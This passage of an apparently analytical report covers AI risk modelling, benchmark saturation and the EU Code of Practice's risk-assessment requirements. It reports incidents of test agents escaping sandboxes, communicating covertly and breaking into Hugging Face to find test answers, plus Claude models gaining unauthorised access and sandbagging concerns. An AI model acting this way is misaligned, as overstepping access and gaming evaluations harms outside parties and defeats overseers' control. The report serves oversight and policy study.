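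The risk model also predicts how many frauds will succeed. At 100 attempts per group, the invented risk model predicts 200 successes a year in the low case and 800 in the high case. If companies report half of them, there would be about 25 reports a quarter in the low case and 100 in the high case, so one quarter of crime data could reveal that the trial had failed to detect a dangerous AI model. More than 50 reports in a quarter would put losses above the $40 million rate.

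Suppose 60 reports arrive, which implies 480 successful frauds a year. That number could come from groups making 240 attempts each in the low case or 60 each in the high case. The developer would respond differently to each, perhaps limiting accounts in the low case and restricting the model's help with supplier emails in the high case. Banks and email companies could settle the question if they recorded failed attempts, since the total would be 48,000 attempts a year in the low case and 12,000 in the high case.

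### What monitoring can observe

A developer can see how people use its own service. It might find a customer drafting hundreds of messages in the names of different suppliers, but it could not tell from its logs whether anyone paid. It has no logs for downloaded copies of a model, and criminals can divide their work between several services.

Public incident databases cover more systems, though unevenly. *RiskLens* (2026) describes two of them, the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harms and near harms, and AIAAIC, which also includes controversies. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database had recorded in about six months of 2025. Misuse made up 61% of them and unreliable outputs 27%. The paper attributes its low counts for bias and gradual loss of accuracy to underreporting,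 since companies often keep such failures to themselves. An analyst can search these records for scenarios missing from the risk model, but can't turn the counts into rates without knowing how many people used the systems and how many incidents went unreported.

Near misses are valuable because they happen more often than disasters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. It wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For risk modelling, the log should also record how many tasks the agents ran and which barrier stopped each near miss. Ten near misses a year stopped only by the last barrier are more worrying than 30 stopped by the first.

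Insurance claims and crime statistics measure the harm itself. Insurers record dates and amounts, but only for customers insured against the loss, and claims can take months to settle. Police figures include uninsured victims but miss those who never report the crime. Neither source usually shows whether the criminal used AI, and victims often cannot tell.

Total losses can't settle this either. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that losses from cyber-enabled crime recorded by the FBI grew from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. Its experts expected losses in 2031 to be roughly 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. That difference is about 7% a year over six years, which would be hard to detect in a total that was already growing so fast for several reasons.

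A staggered release would help estimate the model's effect. In the invented example, suppose the developer launches its AI model in some countries six months before others, and fraud losses rise by 40% in the first group and 25% in the second. Dividing 1.40 by 1.25 gives 1.12, so the launch might account for a rise of about 12%. But fraud groups can use the model to attack companies in countries where it is not yet on sale, in which case the comparison would understate its effect.

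### When a risk model goes stale

Touzet and colleagues want developers to keep updating their risk models as they get new evidence from evaluations, incidents and red-teaming. Events that undermine particular estimates should prompt a review, in addition to any reviews the law schedules.

New tools are one example. Suppose an update lets the AI model in the invented example make phone calls, and a reassuring voice raises the chance that a company approves a false payment from 0.25 to 0.45. Expected harm after the quiet trial would rise from $23 million to $41 million. The decision based on the trial's finding about step two would then be out of date, even though the finding itself would still be correct.

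A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, had left a gap for eleven months. The company then revised its earlier risk estimate for known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. The Next Web indicated the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the earlier invented example, fraud losses would have been about $9 million higher than the developer thought if the five-hour safeguard had been off for eleven months. A risk model that includes a safeguard's benefit therefore needs evidence that the safeguard works and regular evidence that it is switched on for every group of users.

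The way people use a product can change without any change to the product itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff heavily used an internal model, called Model 2, for coding, agentic work and generating data, although the company had no plans to release it. An estimate that starts from the release date would leave out all of this use.

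A developer doesn't have to repeat every test for every model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company may omit demanding tests, such as uplift trials, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is sound value-of-information reasoning if the developer has first checked that the tools, safeguards and users are still the same.

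### Benchmarks that no longer separate models

Risk indicators go stale too. A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models from one another and their scores are close to the highest anyone can reach. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this with an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

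The index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation, when the gap between the scores is half the standard error. It falls to 0.02 when the gap is twice the standard error. Top models can cluster at a low score, so the index can be high even when they haven't mastered the tasks.

Of the 60 benchmarks in one study, 29 had high or very high saturation, including about 43% of those less than two years old. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, although only eight benchmarks were private. Models can still become good at the tasks when the questions are private. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones.

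Cybench, which was not in that sample, has also become saturated. Murray and colleagues' cyber study, published in December 2025, reported that the leading model scored 55%. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 100% on the 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic runs, and Claude Mythos Preview matched it in April. Differences in how the evaluators ran the tests may explain part of the increase. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company had judged other public hacking tests "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025.

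Benchmark saturation is a serious problem for the early mappings from Cybench scores to risk. Their curves end at the hardest Cybench task, so they give the same estimate for every model that can solve it, even if later models are much better at hacking. In the invented example, the first-tier benchmark flagged 95% of high cases and 40% of low ones. If general progress led it to flag all high cases and 98% of low ones, then by Bayes' rule a flag would leave the chance of the high case almost unchanged at 17%. The absence of a flag would still be informative, so a saturated benchmark can still help to clear a small, cheap model.

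Developers have responded by dropping tests. Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its automated tests of AI research skills were saturated or nearly so, and no longer useful for ruling out a dangerous level of ability. It relied partly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely even with three months of improvements to the tools around the model, and five thought it likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and found that they had either been judging by an easier standard or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic does not mention a similar check of the eleven reassuring answers, and rechecking answers on only one side tends to bias the result towards the other.

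By September, Anthropic had a new test called CoBench. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. CoBench is closer to the real work than the old tests were, but Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the older Opus 5 on it, even though staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful.

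Saturation can also make a worrying score hard to interpret. A version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored in the range of concern on a test of its ability to run influence campaigns. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated. If the result is inconclusive, it gives no reason to lower the risk estimate, which should stay where it was before the test.

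A team that replaces a benchmark should run the old and new versions on the same few models while scores on each version still differ from model to model. It can then place the new scores on the old risk curve for the range where the two versions overlap. Experts will have to extend the curve beyond that range.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and looking for its answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in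 its products so that it could measure the models' full ability.

None of Murray and colleagues' nine cyber scenarios covers this incident, because each begins with a human attacker. It belongs among loss-of-control scenarios, with hacking skill as the hazard. It also happened before any release, so a risk model that started with customers would have missed it. Anthropic's threat model for misaligned AI is a closer match, but it concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. OpenAI's agents began in a restricted environment and gained access by breaking in. An analyst should therefore treat access as something that can grow during a scenario.

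STPA, which looks for unsafe decisions, fits the case well. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the affected system and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how the agents had been communicating. Restarting the tests was an unsafe control action in that context, although it might have been reasonable if the only problem had been a broken server.

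Published assessments had covered part of the scenario. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that several independent tests had already shown that leading models could carry out this kind of attack, though the details would have been hard to predict. The UK AI Security Institute had also described a near miss in which a model was accidentally given an impossible hacking challenge and tried to get into the evaluation system itself, so an impossible task was a known starting point for this behaviour. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

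The tests of hacking skill did not show how likely a model was to attack an outside company to improve its score. One of the independent investigators wrote a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Someone can expect a model to have a capability and still be surprised by how the model uses it.

OpenAI then built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. In a risk model, the hours a model runs without those protections may therefore matter more than a modest difference in skill. OpenAI also found that its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring already knowing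 about this incident. A fairer test would use kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor's designers had not seen.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute reported. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such disclosures, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

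A few surprising events can justify a large revision. In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks it 90% likely that breaches happen in 1% of major test campaigns and 10% likely that they happen in 20%. Its average estimate of the breach rate is 2.9%. If its next campaign ends in a breach, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher rate to 69% and the average estimate to 14%. A breach at another company should change the estimate less, because safeguards differ and outsiders hear about failures more often than about uneventful tests. Anthropic publishes its ratings in words without numbers, so outsiders can't check whether its revision was the right size.

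### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

No published study appears to have compared the total harm that an AI risk model predicted with the harm that followed. Murray and colleagues ask readers not to treat their cyber results as forecasts, which makes the results hard to fault but gives them no track record. Jackson and colleagues list validation among the field's open problems. The evidence so far comes from forecasts of single quantities and is mixed.

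Forecasters have tended to underestimate test scores. In a tournament that began in 2022, specialists gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave 9%, 7% and 20%. For 2025, the median forecast for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that many respondents failed to extend the existing trend, and that many expected companies not to publish high hacking scores.

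For practical uplift, forecasters made the opposite error and predicted too large an effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with the result of a randomised trial of laboratory work. The median virologist expected 30% of participants to succeed with the internet alone and 40% with a language model as well. Superforecasters expected 8% and 16%, which was much closer to the results but still overestimated the model's effect. They judged the difficulty of the work better, but their medians implied that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' implied an increase of a third. A risk model multiplies a baseline by an uplift, so an analyst should check a forecaster's record on each separately.

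A risk model based on both kinds of forecast would underestimate capability and overestimate its effect. The two errors could cancel out, making the total look accurate by luck. Two kinds of forecast are too few to establish a general pattern, but they are a good reason to check the steps of a risk model as well as its total.

Analysts will never be able to fully check some forecasts. For example, the forecast of cybercrime losses in 2031 compares two futures, and only one of them will happen. Analysts can learn more by recording dated predictions, with ranges, for quantities they can observe within months, such as attempts per group, the share of attempts that banks block and the average loss. If an analyst gives 90% ranges for 20 such quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only 12 do, the analyst should widen the ranges in the rest of the risk model, including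 those for catastrophes that nobody can check.

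## What the EU rules require and what developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable AI models in the European Union to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about what assessing and mitigating these risks means in practice.

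The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. But its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can assess the signatories' work against the Code.

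### The measures that concern risk modelling

The Code divides the work into commitments, and each commitment into numbered measures. These matter most for risk modelling:

| Measure | What the developer commits to do |
|---|---|
| 2.2 Scenarios | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk |
| 3.1 Model-independent information | Gather evidence that isn't tied to one model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews |
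| 3.2 Evaluations | Test the model's capabilities, propensities and effects, partly through open-ended testing |
| 3.3 Risk modelling | Build on the scenarios with state-of-the-art methods |
| 3.4 Risk estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm |
| 3.5 Monitoring | Keep gathering evidence after release |
| 4.1 Acceptance | Set criteria for an acceptable risk and apply them with a safety margin |
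| 7.3 Reporting | Give the AI Office the results of the analysis and the tests |
| 7.6 Updates | Revise the report when the case for release weakens |

Every signatory to the Code must cover four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. It must also look for other risks. For developers that don't yet have a framework, METR (2025) gives a complete example, drawn mainly from the Code.

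Measure 3.4 sets a loose requirement for estimating harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". In the invented fraud example, expected harm was $23 million a year if the trial raised no alarm and $57 million if it did. A developer could call both figures moderate, although only the higher one justified the safeguard.

The release decision itself depends mainly on capability. For the four named risks, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers that developers define "in terms of model capabilities". They may also include propensities or risk estimates, but don't have to. A developer could therefore spend months estimating harm and then decide on release by checking whether the model had reached a capability tier. The developer must take the risk analysis into account, but the Code doesn't specify how.

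The safety margin makes up for some of this. It has to allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, safeguards that attackers get round, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Developers therefore have a reason to track how accurate their assessments prove to be. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark results and overestimated how much language models would help novices in a laboratory, so a developer that relies on such forecasts should adjust its margin accordingly.

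"State of the art" is also hard to enforce. The Code defines it as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop could not agree on what the state of the art was for risk modelling. A reviewer can still ask a developer why it chose its method, because Measure 10.1 requires developers that rely on a state-of-the-art method to keep a record of their reasons.

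### Whether the scenarios have to shape the tests

The Code does not directly instruct developers to use their risk model to choose which tests to run. Under Measure 3.2, the design of evaluations "will be informed by the model-independent information" from Measure 3.1. Measure 3.3 then requires the risk modelling to take account of everything gathered under the same commitment, including the test results.

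In the EU rules, the step from a risk model back to the choice of tests depends on one remark, that the elements of the analysis "may overlap and may need to be implemented recursively". This covers testing a model, building a risk model and then choosing better tests. But because the wording is "may need", a developer that stops after the first round can argue that it didn't need to repeat the analysis.

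Appendix 3 links scenarios to evaluations more firmly. It requires developers to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario could. Testers need to know who those actors are, so they need the scenario before they test. The test must also match the model's expected use, including the tools it will have. How deeply developers test safeguards depends on how heavily the decision to accept the risk relies on them. This is close to value-of-information reasoning, since it directs effort to the evidence that supports the decision.

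Scenarios also help determine whether a developer can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation. Appendix 2.2 allows this when a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different scenario and know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. A model with unchanged scores could fail this test if it gained the ability to make phone calls, because the calls might create a different route to harm.

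Under these provisions, the scenario affects how a developer runs a test and whether it can omit one, but the developer doesn't have to choose tests by finding the most important uncertain step. Under the Code, measures should be read in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. On that reading, a set of tests unrelated to any scenario is inadequate, but the AI Office would have a stronger case if it cited the mismatch between the test conditions and the attackers in the scenario.

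An earlier version was more explicit. The March 2025 text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, required evaluations to inform risk indicators for the relevant scenarios. Several other links changed between March and July:

| Part of the work | March 2025 draft | July 2025 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | At least one for each risk, with its pathways to harm and its sources | Number and level of detail as "appropriate" |
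| Risk modelling | One optional way to develop scenarios | Required, with state-of-the-art methods |
| Estimates | Drawn from the scenarios, and in numbers where possible and appropriate | Numbers, words or a mixture |
| Evaluations | Must inform risk indicators for relevant scenarios | Design informed by model-independent information |
| Acceptance tiers | Could rest on scenarios or expected harm; developer had to relate each tier to a harmful outcome | Rest on capabilities; risk estimates optional |

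The final version makes risk modelling compulsory, which the March version did not, but it omits the sentence that would have obliged developers to connect each test to a scenario. The final version still allows a developer that wants to do the work well to adopt the March wording on evaluations as an internal rule.

### What the AI Office receives

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, the report must include much of what a reviewer of a risk model would want. It must describe the results of the risk modelling, give the risk estimates and explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at full ability, which shows how much of the claimed safety depends on the safeguards.

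For each relevant evaluation, the developer provides at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what kind of task the model faced, but they are of little use for detecting rare failures. If a broken tool spoiled one attempt in ten, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples came from a spoiled attempt.

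Measure 7.2, which gets less attention but is just as useful, requires the developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for release would fail. In a risk model, these are the values at which an estimate crosses the decision point, such as the 177 attempts per group in the invented fraud example. A developer that has calculated these values can complete this part of the report in an afternoon. A developer without a risk model can offer only general statements about new capabilities.

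The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs. Other grounds for an update include new tools, changes in use, and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests. A benchmark becoming saturated could be one such development if the case for release relied on it. If the developer makes a change to the model that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

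The grounds for an update include serious incidents and near misses "involving the model or a similar model", so incidents at other companies count too. Developers judge similarity partly from public information. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, any signatory with a comparable model had reason to check whether its own case for release was still valid.

A signatory to the Code whose model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The report must cover the chain of events and the resulting harm, and a root-cause analysis follows later. Together, these are almost a completed risk scenario, with facts in place of estimates. The Code asks developers to investigate incidents "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment", so an analyst should be able to identify the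 risk-model parameter that each incident changed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require developers to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

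The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce that risk. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

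The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

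The AI Office can find out whether a developer has a risk model by requesting documents. Judging the model's quality is harder because the Office needs expertise in each kind of harm and some estimates of its own for comparison. It has started to buy both through a tender, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued at €9,080,000. Five of the tender's six lots cover CBRN risks, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks.

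The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets an order for the work, which the Code does not. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, "informing further work on evaluations". The Commission therefore expects its contractors to start from a risk model, but has no equally clear rule for developers.

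FAR.AI leads the CBRN work, which lasts three years. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues developed their method. GovAI is one of the subcontractors. The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs to the end of 2028.

Nine million euros is a modest sum for this work. Divided equally, it would give each lot about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years, to cover risk models, new tests and regular monitoring. The contractors will also build tests that only the Commission can see. This keeps the questions out of developers' training data but also prevents outside researchers from checking whether a test fits its harm scenario. The AI Office could publish outlines of the risk models and keep only the test questions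 private.

SaferAI's approach could become the standard by default, so it would be sensible to have a second team model one of the same risks independently. Nobody has yet shown how much two competent teams' estimates would differ. If they differed by a factor of ten, the AI Office would need to know that before using either one to challenge a developer.

### What Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

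AI Frontiers' undated article *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* found that no company's framework fully addressed all four named risks. Anthropic's did not deal with manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Some of these gaps have narrowed, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tested models for manipulation. Coverage shows only that a developer looked at a risk. A reviewer also needs to know whether the developer wrote down scenarios, estimated likelihood and harm, and chose tests to fit particular steps in those scenarios.

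Google DeepMind's published work connects scenarios to tests most clearly, because the company built its cyber challenges around representative attacks and their bottlenecks. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon also addresses deliberate underperformance in CBRN tests, a risk that Appendix 3.2 requires developers to minimise.

The estimate of harm is the weak point. Google defines its dangerous level for cyberattacks in terms of "expected harm", which suggests a calculation, but the report on Gemini 3 Pro gives no figure for it. Although readers can see which scenarios the tests came from, they can't see how Google got from the results to its decision.

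Anthropic is more explicit about what some results would mean. Readers can compare the next model's score on CoBench, the test based on past engineering problems, with the company's 85% mark. However, that mark relates to whether a model could replace research staff, and doesn't show how likely harm would be if it could.

Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned models as "low" but gives no numbers. This rating satisfies the Code's requirement for an estimate, so a developer can comply with Measure 3.4 and still leave outsiders unable to judge how large the risk is.

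Anthropic's handling of the influence-campaign test is a weaker example. It classed a worrying score as inconclusive partly because the targets were simulated. The simulated targets were part of the test's design, so Anthropic could have decided beforehand how much weight to give a high score.

GPT-6 Astra sometimes refuses dangerous tasks during capability tests, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes. This choice matters a great deal to risk modellers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, calls it defensible but objects that OpenAI did not distinguish it from a technical choice in its report on the model.

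Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. Counting refusals as successes gives a score of 70%. An attacker who can't get past the refusals would succeed at 30% of the tasks, and one who can would succeed at between 30% and 70%. The 70% figure is a sensible upper limit for ruling out a dangerous capability, but it would be a mistake to use it as the chance that an attacker completes a step. If a developer publishes all three counts, an analyst can work out the right figure for each scenario.

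The same report is less satisfactory on oversight. Martino Lena recounts that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and that OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. In a loss-of-control scenario, expected harm depends on how often the model attempts something unsafe and how often the monitor misses it. If, again hypothetically, the share missed rises from 10% to 20%, risk stays level only if the model makes half as many attempts. To judge the release, a reader would need estimates of both rates for the old model and the new one. OpenAI also undertook not to accept any further loss of monitorability, which is a useful commitment if it defines how monitorability is measured and what the limit is.

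OpenAI's framework defines severe harm, and Righetti used a bioterrorism model to show how an analyst can connect a test result to that definition. A Model Report ought to contain this kind of link.

### Reasons for disclosing little

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this work private. A detailed account of how an AI model could help with an attack might help an attacker, especially if it identifies the hardest step and the best way around it. A published test can end up in a model's training data, and a high score on it then means little. Details of a safeguard can show people how to evade it, and a description of a model's design may help competitors.

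The Code accepts most of these reasons. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office gets the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A developer may therefore have done more work than its public summary shows.

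Martino Lena argues that giving the AI Office access doesn't solve the problem, because developers still decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A company can meet the requirements while disclosing little, and choices such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing can pass as purely technical. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of such choices. Each developer would explain what it decided for every item, but the list wouldn't prescribe the answers. The AI Office could then compare companies and question those whose decisions were unusual.

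The proposal would work well for risk modelling, where many of the important choices recur, such as which scenarios to reject, what baseline to use and how to treat a disputed result. Its main weakness is that companies could respond with standard, lawyer-approved paragraphs. Asking for a number or a date at each point, where one exists, would make that harder.

Developers also withhold more than the case for secrecy supports. That case covers test questions, technical details of an attack and the workings of safeguards, but rarely the definition of "low", the result that would have stopped a release, or the general name of the step that a test was meant to inform. Murray and colleagues published nine cyber risk models, and Righetti published estimates for a bioterrorism scenario, without giving instructions for an attack. Developers could disclose at least that much about common cyber scenarios.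 For biological risks, where naming a bottleneck step could help an attacker, it may be right for developers to give the steps only to the AI Office and qualified outside evaluators, and to publish the total estimate with its range.

Outside evaluators can check things the public can't, but only if they get access in time. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, then promised a few days later to embed outside evaluators in the company. The Code requires qualified independent evaluators in most cases but doesn't specify which ones, so leaving out one institute isn't necessarily a breach. The AI Office has asked for expert advice on embedded evaluations in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on the subject.

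### A reviewer's checklist

These questions apply to a full Model Report or an internal risk assessment. A public summary may leave out work the developer did, so a missing answer there is a reason to ask the developer for more information. The signs in the last column are stronger evidence when they appear in the full document.

| Question | Part of the Code | Sign that the work was not done |
|---|---|---|
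| 1. Does each risk have a scenario that runs from an actor or a failure to a harm in countable units? | Measure 2.2 | The "scenario" is the name of a risk or a capability, such as "cyber offence" |
| 2. Which scenarios did the developer reject, and why? | Measures 2.1 and 2.2 | No rejected scenarios exist, or every chosen one copies a past incident |
| 3. How likely and how severe is the harm, compared with what baseline? | Measure 3.4 | A rating has no definition, or a test score stands in for the estimate |
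| 4. Which step or quantity does each evaluation inform? | Measures 3.2 and 3.3 | The list of tests would be the same if the risk model didn't exist |
| 5. What result would have changed the decision, and when did the developer settle this? | Measure 4.1 | The threshold has no date, or the developer found fault with the test only after a bad score |
| 6. Do the testers' skills, time, tools and safeguards match the scenario and the planned release? | Appendix 3 | One set-up serves every kind of attacker, or the test kept safeguards that users can remove |
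| 7. What did the results change in the risk model? | Commitment 3 | Every estimate is the same before and after testing, with no explanation |
| 8. What would reopen the assessment, and who is watching for it? | Measures 3.5, 7.2 and 7.6 | The only trigger is a calendar date, or nobody collects the data that would set it off |

A reviewer with little time can pick one important test result and check whether it traces back to a step in a scenario and a reason for testing that step before others, and forward to a revised estimate and a decision. If any of these is missing, the reviewer should ask for it next, since more test results wouldn't supply it.
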